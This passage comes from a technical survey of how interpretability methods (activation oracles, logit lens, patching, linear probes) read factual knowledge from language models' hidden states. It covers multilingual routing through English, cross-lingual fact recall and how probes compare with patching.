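A test in AObench is also called PersonaQA, but Bauer and colleagues describe its questions as being about the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Its scores may therefore not measure whether an oracle can read facts about invented people.

### Absent, unreadable or overridden

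If a readout misses an attribute that the inspected model has learned, the attribute may be absent from the hidden states at the entity's name, it may be present in a form that the decoding model can't interpret, or the decoding model may receive it but answer from what it learned in its own training.

The fact could plausibly be absent from the hidden state, because the check on the inspected model used a different prompt from the readout. The check used "Gravos Brixuna is from", so the model could use all its layers and the cue "is from" to retrieve the country at the last word. The readout used "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which doesn't call for a country. Facts from fine-tuning may be stored partly in the weights of later attention heads, as Geva and colleagues found for some other facts. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles did better on PersonaQA with the states of the whole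 sentence than with only the state at the last token of the name, so some of the information may lie outside that token.

The information is unlikely to be completely absent, however, because the oracles did better than narrower decoding models on the same task and the probe did somewhat better than guessing. The probe's low score isn't good evidence of absence, because the probe had about 16 training examples for each attribute value and each state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

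The most natural explanation for the zeros on the Fantasy version is that the decoding model couldn't read the form in which the states held the information, since it had no word for "Veloria". Decoding can also fail when the model has the facts but the states are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's states and tested it on the relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset. Its average accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.64 for a copy of Llama, even though Ministral answered such questions well from text. For the passage about paella, it gave Japan as the dish's place of origin.

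The researchers concede that they may not have trained Ministral well enough. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* supports this possibility, reporting that a small Qwen model can decode Llama's states. A trained adapter converts each state into inputs for Qwen, which reconstructs the source text, and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstruction. The answers scored 0.62, compared with 0.48 for LIT using a copy of Llama. Reading the reconstruction shows whether an error arose in decoding or in answering. But the training rewards recovering the source text, so it doesn't encourage adding "France" to "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The method wouldn't reveal facts that only the inspected model knows unless the training changed.

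The shuffled version uses ordinary words such as "France" and "skiing", so unfamiliar words can't explain the failures on it. The decoding model's own beliefs are a better explanation, and LIT's preference for countries that fit the names is consistent with this. This explanation works poorly for the Fantasy version, because an ordinary Llama has no beliefs about Gravos Brixuna that could override the hidden state. So no single explanation seems to cover both versions, unless the attributes were mostly absent from the hidden states in both.

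Two measurements would help to separate the explanations. For Mohammad Aziz, they would give roughly these results:

| Measurement | Absent | Unreadable | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe trained on many people per country | about the level of guessing | clearly higher | clearly higher |
| Probability that the decoding model gives to "France", compared with its value for a model that never learned this | unchanged | unchanged | higher, though "Pakistan" may still come first |

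The probe needs a much larger dataset, perhaps thousands of invented people from ten countries. Even then, a low score wouldn't rule out a non-linear encoding. Another way to test states the decoding model can't read would be to train it on the states of some invented people and test it on those of others. If its accuracy rose well above chance, the states already contained the attributes.

The probability measurement compares two inspected models on identical text, so the input can't explain a difference. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar design with secret words instead of people. Three models, fine-tuned from the same original to conceal different words, received the same messages, and a verbalizer trained only on the original described their states. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the inspected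 model's secret word 12–25% of the time. A decoding model can thus report something it never learned, even when the inspected model's weights differ from those of the model it was trained on. A single secret word is probably much easier to find than one of several hundred facts tied to particular names, which may be why PersonaQA's results are so much worse.

Training the decoding model on the fine-tuned model's states isn't a safe remedy. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reported in July 2026 that oracles trained this way can become worse at naming the concept the model conceals. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which two models give different answers, then checking whether the decoding model changes its answer when it receives the other model's states. With invented people, one could teach one copy of a model that Ada Trell plays the tuba and another that she plays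 the harp, then give both sets of states to a decoding model whose training data never mentioned her.

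## In which language do facts appear inside a multilingual model?

Nearly all the experiments so far used English prompts and expected English answers. With prompts in other languages, a readout can identify the right fact but mislead us about how the model represents it, because the decoding step may determine the language of the readout. Suppose a model reads "Miles Davis joue de la" and is about to write "trompette". If the logit lens gives "trumpet" at a middle layer, the model may have recalled the English word and still need to translate it, or it may have recalled something that belongs to neither language.

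### "Flower" on the way from French to Chinese

The pattern is common in Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter version four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" without a translation. The model correctly answered 花, but the logit lens, applied to intermediate layers at the end of the prompt, gave "flower".

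In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. For Chinese, the researchers chose 139 words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could compare the probabilities of the two directly. They repeated the tests in German, French and Russian. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

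| Layers | Entropy of the projection | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

The entropy would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, so the first phase is close to uniform.

Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely a state lines up with the rows $w_t$ of the unembedding matrix. They call this its token energy, $E(h)$:

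$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_t\,\cos^2(h, w_t)}{\mathrm{mean}_{t,t'}\,\cos^2(w_t, w_{t'})}$$

A typical row of the matrix would score about 100%. The hidden states scored about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. So although English dominates the projection, much of the state lies in directions that hardly affect the projection. The researchers conclude that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie nearer to English words than to Chinese ones, which would make English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

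### Three explanations for the English word

The model may route its computation through English, recalling an English word and translating it later. Alternatively, the state may represent a concept that all the languages share, which the unembedding matrix maps to an English word because the model saw much more English in training. The readout may also be biased toward English because more English words are single tokens.

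Routing and shared concepts can produce the same top word. In a simple example, the vocabulary has two tokens and each state has two components, one for the concept of a trumpet and one for language (positive for English, negative for French). The rows of $W_U$ are $(1, 1)$ for "trumpet" and $(0.6, -1)$ for "trompette".

| State | Score of "trumpet" | Score of "trompette" | Probability of "trumpet" |
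|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only, $(3, 0)$ | 3 | 1.8 | 0.77 |
| Concept and English, $(3, 1)$ | 4 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Concept and French, $(3, -2)$ | 1 | 3.8 | 0.06 |

The state $(3, 0)$ contains nothing about language, yet "trumpet" still ranks first because its row has the larger concept component.

Tokenisation seems to matter. All the Chinese words that Wendler and colleagues chose were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. In the repetition task, Chinese rose together with English or faster, whereas in the other languages English rose first. But tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, since English came first even for Chinese in the translation and gap-filling tasks, which used the same single-token words.

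Latin letters in a projection aren't always English. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) describes romanised word pieces (fragments of words from other scripts, spelled in Latin letters) that become legible in a model's last ten layers. It treats them as a sign of what the lens can decode, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

### Nouns, verbs and borrowed steering vectors

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models really do route other languages through English, based on tests with whole sentences instead of single words. As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". It did not show English versions of "du" and "le".

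Each of four models wrote 720 sentences, and a word counted as routed through English if its English equivalent appeared in the projections. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training. Nouns and verbs generally scored higher than function words. That fits the idea that English carries the meaning, but tokenisation could produce part of the difference, because French and Dutch function words are short and very common, so they are more likely to have their own tokens.

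In their second experiment, Schut and colleagues added steering vectors to the model's hidden states. A steering vector is a direction that pushes the output towards a topic, such as animals. They computed vectors from sentences in each language and used them to steer text in each language. The English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They reason that if the model used a universal space, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

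This is better evidence than the projections because it doesn't depend on the unembedding matrix to identify the language. But it isn't conclusive, because a model trained mostly on English may extract the topic of an English sentence more cleanly. The English vector would then be a less noisy estimate of a shared concept.

### Changing the language without changing the concept

If concept and language are separate parts of a state, it should be possible to change one and keep the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this by patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then patched the state at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer and position of the second.

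| Layer patched | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

The state at the end of the prompt evidently contains the output language from about layer 12 and the concept only from about layer 16. To get the remaining combination, "book" in Chinese, the researchers instead replaced the states at the word for "lemon", from a given layer upwards. This worked when the starting layer was 15 or lower.

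These results could still come from a model that represents concepts separately in each language and has a separate translation route for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five prompts whose input words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each language had its own incompatible representation, averaging should have made the right Chinese word less probable, but it became *more* probable. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the gain seems to come from cancelling out what is particular to each language. Five other models also translated better from the average, including Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual.

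In a further test, Llama 2 wrote definitions from the averaged states that were about as good as those it wrote when given the word itself. The words were simple and mostly named things one can draw. The researchers did not test concepts tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

The averaging experiment is strong evidence that languages share concept representations, but it doesn't show whether the shared representation is English. If Llama turned all five input words into a representation of the English word "book", the average would represent "book" too, and translation would work just as well.

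Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, come closer to isolating an English component. They chose sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, and patched the state at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one. When the successful prompt asked for English, patching at layers 15 and 16 made the model switch to English. A state from an unrelated sentence or an average over many sentences worked equally well, so the switch did not depend on the particular sentence.

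The content appeared one layer later. On multiple-choice reading questions, patching a state from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Patching a state from a different question never raised accuracy much above the 25% expected from guessing. Output languages other than English were settled only around layer 24.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default towards English. The switching experiment alone doesn't show this, because the donor prompts asked for English and their states could carry that instruction. The late arrival of the other languages is better evidence for a default. If the interpretation is right, the language component in the two-token example would already be positive when the concept arrives, so the middle state would be more like $(3, 1)$ than $(3, 0)$. That would favour routing over a neutral concept,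 at least in this model.

### Does the lens choose the language?

Other recent results suggest that the logit lens exaggerates the role of English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares it with a method that doesn't use the unembedding matrix. This method fits a statistical cluster to each language's hidden states and finds the cluster that best matches a new state. In the third quarter of the network, it gave much more weight to the language of the task and less to English than the logit lens did. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

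This comparison shows only that the states keep traces of the prompt's language, which is compatible with all three explanations. The researchers read the states around the middle of the prompt, where a state could belong to the French cluster because the surrounding words are French, even if the model later recalls its answer in English.

The tuned lens also favoured the task's language, but this may only be because it is trained to match the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

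*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) demonstrates this more directly by fitting the Jacobian lens, which averages the effects of a state on later outputs, once on English text and once on Chinese text. On Ministral-3-8B, the two versions gave different top tokens for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while versions fitted on different samples of the same language did so for only 1–10%. For 39 of 80 prompts on a Qwen model, the English version gave a token in Latin script and the Chinese version gave a Chinese one.

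Since both versions read the same hidden state, the language of the top token can depend on the lens. The logit lens has no fitting corpus, but the model learns its unembedding matrix from a mixture of languages, which may also affect the top token's language. The result doesn't show that the hidden states are neutral.

If the training mixture matters, models trained on a smaller share of English should project to fewer English words. Bayazit and colleagues found this pattern on translation prompts that involve no English. English competed strongly with the right answer in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23-8B, and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 with BLOOM-560M, whose training text was 31% English. On Chinese prompts, Llama 2's middle-to-upper layers projected mostly to English, while BLOOM's projected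 to a mix of languages including English, French, Spanish and German.

A mixture of languages is easier to explain if the hidden state represents a concept that lies near words in several languages than if the model translates everything into one language. But BLOOM is a poor model for this test, because Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often just returns the input token when applied to BLOOM.

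The evidence on Japanese is more limited. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study, used the logit lens to compare Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens earlier than the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking were similar until the last few layers, where Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, the study could only separate English from non-English tokens, so it can't show that any model uses Japanese as its intermediate language.

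### Relation, language, answer

A model can translate "lemon" without recalling a fact about lemons. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) applied cross-language patching to facts. They used XGLM and EuroLLM, which were trained on a broad range of languages, and mT5, which has a separate encoder for the input. They patched the state at the last token of an English prompt into the same layer of a prompt in another language.

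For example, the English prompt might be "France's capital is", and the Spanish one "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). In XGLM and EuroLLM, patching the English prompt's state into the Spanish prompt at middle layers often produced the capital in Spanish. The English state had supplied the relation but not yet the output language. At somewhat later layers, it also supplied the language, so patching it into a Spanish question about Germany's capital could produce Germany's capital in English. The state contained the English prompt's own answer only at still later layers.

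The last token therefore encodes the relation first, then the language, then the answer. Dumas and colleagues found that the output language appears before the concept. The two results are compatible because the output language is a large part of the task in a translation prompt, much as the relation is in a factual prompt.

An English request works on a subject that the model has read in Spanish, which is useful for reading subject states. The subject state must be in a form that both languages can use. But the model prepares to answer in a particular language before it extracts the answer, so it could extract a Spanish answer directly, without an English one in between. It could still go through English, because a state can carry both an instruction to answer in Spanish and an English version of the answer.

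Fierro and colleagues always patched from English, so they didn't test whether a Korean request works equally well on an Arabic subject. They also studied only facts that the models got right, which left very few in some languages. EuroLLM correctly completed 2,332 facts in English, 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese, and they excluded Japanese from their analysis of that model.

A small experiment by Schut and colleagues also suggests that models represent facts in a form shared across languages. They mixed the hidden states for prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" with those for the Dutch translations, in varying proportions. The models still named the right capital about as often as their accuracy in each language separately would predict. The language of the answer changed with the mixture, though the models tended to answer in English.

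### Ottawa inside, Toronto outside

Models don't answer equally well in every language, though a shared representation should let them. Llama 2 7B answered "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, although the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in English at its middle layers. Wang and colleagues collected cases like this with a dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They used 12 of the languages for Llama 2 and 7 for BLOOM.

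They checked complete answers instead of first tokens. When asked in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica". The Chinese names of the two continents begin with the same token, so a first-token check would have counted this answer as correct.

To find where recall happens, they compared the hidden states at the end of matching prompts in two languages. In Llama 2, states for different relations began to diverge at about layer 9, and states for different subjects of the same relation began to diverge at about layer 12. States for the same fact stayed similar across languages until layer 28 of 32. The model seems to recover the relation and then the answer in a form shared across languages, and to convert the answer into the output language near the end. In the errors they studied, the correct answer rose in the middle layers as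 usual, but a wrong answer in the output language overtook it during the conversion.

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, attribute most failures to a stage before the model converts an English answer into the output language. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts, each in six languages, and it answered 21.3% of the prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first at about layer 21, but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the correct answer never ranked first in English or in the output language.

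The two studies count different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues looked only at facts that a model gets right in English and wrong in another language, which excluded most cases where the model lacks the fact. Lu and colleagues classified every wrong answer, which may include facts that their small model doesn't know in any language. They also required the English answer to rank first, so they counted an answer in second place as a failure of recall.

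Some recall failures seem to depend on the prompt's language. At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at the end of 43.3% of English prompts but 32.7% of prompts in other languages. The model may store Thailand's religion but fail to retrieve it when prompted in Korean because it doesn't identify the relation.

### Repairs and what they imply

If the last layers turn a correct answer into a wrong one, skipping them should help. To skip them, Wang and colleagues fitted one linear map per language from a late layer to the final state, using 25 correctly answered facts per relation and the method that Hernandez and colleagues had used for relations. Lu and colleagues instead added translation and recall vectors to the hidden states. The translation vector is the average difference between states for explicit translation prompts and states for factual prompts. The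 recall vector is the average state from prompts that contain five worked examples.

| Repair | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear shortcut | Llama 2 7B | accuracy | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Linear shortcut | BLOOM-560M | accuracy | 43.2% | 51.7% |
| Translation vector | Llama-3.2-3B | correct English answers converted correctly | 39.6% | 67.7% |

Using both vectors together raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by 37.6 in the weakest language. The same vectors were used for all five non-English languages and all ten relations. This is good evidence that the model had more knowledge than it normally used in those languages. But five worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy even more, so the vectors are more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

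The translation vector also supports the claim that conversion is a separate step. When Lu and colleagues asked the model to translate the English answers, it got 56.1% right, so it could often produce the words that it failed to produce when recalling the facts. MLP sublayers in layers 22 to 27 contributed most to both tasks, though their activity was only partly similar across the two. Fierro and colleagues likewise found that MLP sublayers do most of the extraction in most languages other than English, while attention does more of it in English. Conversion may explain that difference.

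But the step through English may not be necessary. In Lu and colleagues' data, the model ranked the correct English answer first in its middle layers but still gave a wrong final answer on about 17% of all prompts. If the model converts 39.6% of correct English answers into correct final answers, then it had both on about 11% of prompts, which is only about half of the 21.3% it got right. This estimate is rough because the conversion rate comes from a test set and averages over languages. Still, it suggests that many correct answers never had a top-ranked English version.

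A comparison by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took the logit lens's top token at the layer where their shortcut begins and translated it into the output language. For Llama 2, this gave 13.9% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the model itself. They blame the translation tools, and single tokens are hard to translate. That layer, the 30th of 32, also comes after conversion has begun. Even so, reading English words from a late layer and translating them with a dictionary is unlikely to recover a model's answers.

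Newer models still answer inconsistently across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled repeated answers from Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick, and found that the distribution of answers to the same question varied systematically with the language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) had models move between languages while answering. Its best strategy improved consistency across languages by six points more than the accuracy gain alone would predict. Some facts evidently become easier to retrieve after a change of language, so a failed readout from a Bulgarian prompt is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact.

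How often a fact occurs in the training data matters within each language too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that one model recalled facts in Russian almost perfectly once they had occurred more than a thousand times. The model may learn facts, or at least how to express them, partly language by language. But facts that are common in Russian text are probably also common in English text. Comparing facts that are equally frequent in English but differ in how often they appear in Russian would help separate the effects of Russian and English frequency.

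## How do these readouts compare with trained probes on the same facts?

A linear probe learns only from its training labels, so it is a useful baseline for readouts that use a language model's knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared patching with linear probes on GPT-J in 2024. Patching did significantly better on six of twelve relations and significantly worse on one, but parts of the design favoured patching.

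### Twelve relations in GPT-J

The researchers started with 33 relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset. They kept a fact only if GPT-J gave the attribute within 20 tokens when prompted, then dropped any relation with fewer than 15 remaining facts, leaving 1,453 examples. For each fact, they took the subject's hidden states from five short Wikipedia passages.

Each probe was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's components for each label and converts the sums into probabilities. The researchers trained one probe per layer with three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the data and testing on the rest, so that each third was the test set once. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over source layers.

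| Relation | Probe | Patching | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | neither |
| Fruit, outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | patching |
| Object, broader category | 65.6 | 54.8 | probe |
| Substance, phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | patching |
| Task, tool | 10.1 | 48.1 | patching |
| Company, chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 | patching |
| Country, currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | patching |
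| Food, country | 5.1 | 63.8 | patching |
| Athlete, position | 75.9 | 72.2 | neither |
| Athlete, sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | neither |
| Product, company | 58.9 | 63.2 | neither |
| Star, constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | neither |

The significance tests are weaker than they look. Each layer supplied one pair of scores, but neighbouring layers hold similar states for the same subjects, so the pairs aren't independent. The tests show how consistent a difference is across layers, not whether it would hold for other companies or countries. (The researchers describe the tests as covering a 40-layer model. GPT-J has 28 layers, and the published p-values fit about that number, so this is probably a slip.)

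Averaging over layers also hides that patching did better in early layers and that almost all the cases where it did worse were in late ones. Someone who wants to read an attribute would pick a good layer for each method, and the averages don't show which method would do better at those layers.

### Attributes that the probe could not name

A probe can only predict labels that appear in its training data. This hardly matters for an athlete's sport, because a few sports recur, but most chief executives run only one company. If a test company's chief executive wasn't in the training set, the probe will get it wrong whatever the hidden state contains. The probe's score of 5.0% on chief executives may therefore be close to the best it could have achieved.

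Suppose a dataset has twelve countries, four that use the euro and eight that each have their own currency. If no country is in both the training and test sets, even a perfect probe gets only the four euro countries right, a score of 33%, because it can't predict a currency that wasn't in its training set. Patching can output any word, so it doesn't have this limit.

The probes also had very little training data. Six of the twelve relations had fewer than 40 examples, which left at most 26 for training on states with 4,096 components each.

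In an appendix, Ghandeharioun and colleagues list seven more relations on which the probe scored zero. On three of these, patching scored 61.6% (capital cities), 67.8% (largest cities) and 25.3% (people's fathers). The researchers left all seven out of the main comparison and attributed the zeros to a lack of training examples. For capitals, adding more countries would hardly have helped, since each country has a different capital. The zeros suggest that the researchers split the data by subject. If passages about France had been in both the training and test sets, a probe could have learned to recognise France and answer "Paris".

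The choice of facts also favored patching. The test included only subjects for which GPT-J completed the same phrase correctly with the subject's name typed in, so the phrase was known to work for all of them. This filter doesn't make the states easier for a linear classifier to separate.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) avoids the fixed list of labels by training a linear probe to predict the attribute's row of the unembedding matrix from the subject state. In the four-word example, the target for Miles Davis would be the row for "trumpet", $(1, 0, 0)$. Comparing the prediction with every row could identify an instrument that was not in the training data, if the map generalises that far. The method detected a linearly readable signal in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, for people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Input embeddings carried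 some of the signal, but considerably less than middle and late layers.

### One right answer in 28 attempts

The probe had one attempt per state, while patching could succeed at any of 28 target layers. Suppose that at each target layer, patching has a 5% chance of producing the right answer by luck. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 0.76$$

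In practice, the layers aren't independent. Every run uses the same state and prompt, and inserting the state one layer later changes only a small part of the computation, so neighbouring layers will often repeat the same wrong answer. If the 28 runs fell into five independent groups, with identical outputs within each group, the chance of at least one correct answer would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. If all the outputs were identical, it would be 5%.

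Results from Li and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters in practice. The table compares their any-layer scores for Patchscopes on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over source layers, with its accuracy when patching only from layer 15 into the first layer. The last column roughly estimates how many independent attempts at that single-pair accuracy would produce the any-layer score.

| Relation | One target layer | Any target layer | Equivalent attempts |
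|---|---|---|---|
| Country, currency | 0.11 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Food, country | 0.09 | 0.21 | 2.5 |
| Athlete, position | 0.08 | 0.41 | 6.3 |
| Athlete, sport | 0.16 | 0.73 | 7.5 |
| Product, company | 0.07 | 0.32 | 5.3 |
| Star, constellation | 0.06 | 0.28 | 5.3 |

The 32 target layers thus behaved like between two and eight independent attempts. Sports and positions gained most, as we would expect if luck played a part, because they have few possible answers. But some of the gain may not be luck, because another target layer may work better than the first. A fair protocol would find that layer on separate data and use it for every test example. Li and colleagues also report the one-layer setting twice, with scores for products of 0.07 and 0.14, so small differences between these figures mean little.

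Luck could also explain one of patching's best results in GPT-J. Six independent random guesses at whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas would include the right phase 91% of the time, and patching scored 91.9%. Its accuracy on this relation also barely changed with the source layer (a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 5 to 19 on other relations). Guessing would produce this stability, but it could also occur if the phase were easy to read at every layer.

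By contrast, luck can't explain the 47.8% on chief executives, because there are too many possible names. For that relation, patching recovers something the probe couldn't, even if GPT-J recalled the name only after the patch.

Choosing the best of several attempts also happens outside patching between layers. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) tries to evoke facts about an entity by setting a few neurons at a placeholder. For each entity, it tests nine strengths from 1 to 200 and reports the best result, which it acknowledges "may be optimistic" compared with using one fixed strength.

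### Predicting how much a model knows

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained probes to predict what share of questions about an entity a model will answer correctly, rather than to predict a particular attribute. They call the method KEEN, for Knowledge Estimation of Entities.

They sampled 3,472 subjects from PopQA and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each. The model read "This document describes" followed by the name, and they took the subject states from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the network. They rescaled each component to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged the three states into one vector $z$. The prediction is

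$$\hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\theta$ holds the learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In a second version, $z$ contains the scores from the logit lens, one per vocabulary token, instead of the state's own components. They trained on 65% of the subjects and tested on a separate 20%. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across six models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

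| Input to the probe | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.25–0.32 |
| Output of the last MLP sublayer | 0.49–0.59 |
| Output of the last attention sublayer | 0.50–0.63 |
| Projection, 50 selected tokens | 0.48–0.64 |
| Projection, all tokens | 0.58–0.68 |
| Hidden state | 0.58–0.68 |

Projections and hidden states did equally well, but this follows largely from algebra. Leaving normalisation aside, a weighted sum of token scores is also a weighted sum of the state's components:

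$$\theta \cdot (W_U h) = (W_U^{\top}\theta)\cdot h$$

A probe on the full projection can use nearly the same information as a probe on the hidden state, including information that no reader would notice in the list of top tokens. The 50-token version is a better test of what the projection makes visible, and its correlations were 0.04 to 0.11 lower than the full projection's.

The selected tokens also suggest which features the probe uses. In Pythia 12B, "Senator" and "Players" raised the predicted accuracy, while fragments such as "lys" and "imi" lowered it. AC Milan's state gives "Players" a high score, and the model answered 75% of the questions about the club correctly, against an average of 35% across all subjects. A probe could therefore do well by recognising a football club and predicting the usual accuracy for clubs, without detecting how much the model knows about the particular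 club. A baseline given only the entity's category would show how much of the correlation arises this way.

The popularity baseline may also be too weak, because it uses raw page views. In a second task, predicting the accuracy of biographies that the models wrote, raw page views had a correlation of 0.37 for Vicuna 13B. The logarithm of page views reached 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66, although KEEN remained ahead in every other case.

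The best evidence that KEEN measures more than category and popularity comes from fine-tuning. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects, and applied the probe they had trained beforehand. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. The subject's category and popularity hadn't changed, so the probe must have responded to a change in the hidden state. But that change may have reflected greater familiarity with the name rather than knowledge of particular facts.

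Accuracy on other subjects fell, while their KEEN scores hardly changed. For 85 of these subjects, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24. When the researchers patched their subject states into the second-to-last layer, skipping most of the later layers, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. The patching result supported the probe's indication that the states still held the information.

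KEEN predicts how accurately a model will answer questions about an entity, but it can't identify which facts the model knows. Gottesman and Geva point out that it might predict 55% accuracy for Napoleon without showing that the model doesn't know which military academy he attended.

### Dates, places and amounts

Probes suit numeric attributes better than projection does. A regression probe can predict a number that is nearly right, but projection returns only one token. Llama 2 splits years into single-digit tokens, so the top token for Miles Davis's year of birth (1926) would at best be "1".

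Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2's subject states to predict the coordinates of places and the years historical figures died. The probes explained 88–91% of the variance in coordinates and 79–84% in years of death. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how well such facts could be predicted without a language model. He trained the same kind of regression on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that often occur near it. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so it distinguishes people or places with the same name. He chose the layer for the language models using validation data and tested every method on the same entities.

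| Input to the regression | Latitude / longitude, $R^2$ | Median error, km | Year of death, $R^2$ | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B state | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B state | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

$R^2$ is the share of variance explained.

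A probe can get a high $R^2$ without predicting dates precisely. For example, an error of 84 years could put Miles Davis's death in 1907 instead of 1991. The dataset spans nearly 2,800 years, so placing people in roughly the right century explains most of the variance. The true century alone gives an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, and the country alone gives 0.96 for latitude. Within a century, the predictions from Llama's states had a correlation of just 0.12 with the actual years.

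Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of place or time from associations between words. For example, names of places further east tend to have word vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt". This is a good argument against inferring a map from a high $R^2$. However, the comparison between entity vectors and language models isn't quite equal, because the entity vectors are given the entity's identity, which a language model must infer from the name, and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the test data. They tie with Pythia on $R^2$ for coordinates, but their median error is twice as large.

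How the data are split also matters. When Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, every method's predictions were worse than guessing the average coordinates of the held-out places. With a random split, the probe has been trained on other towns in the same country, so it can place a new town near them.

A probe may also read an attribute other than the intended one. According to *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025), numeric attributes of the same entity are often correlated in Wikidata. A probe for the year of death could do well by reading the year of birth and adding a typical lifespan.

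Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, compared a probe with asking the model directly. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and trained a linear regression on the hidden state at the last token. To keep the regression from learning a US state's typical values, they put all of that state's counties in either the training set or the test set. They compared the rankings of the estimates with those of the true figures.

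On population, the model's written answers were at least as good as the regression's, and often exactly right. On less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the regression did much better. Its rank correlation was about 0.16 higher on average for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, over data on US counties and listed companies. The model's written answers for statistics other than population tended to repeat a few values.

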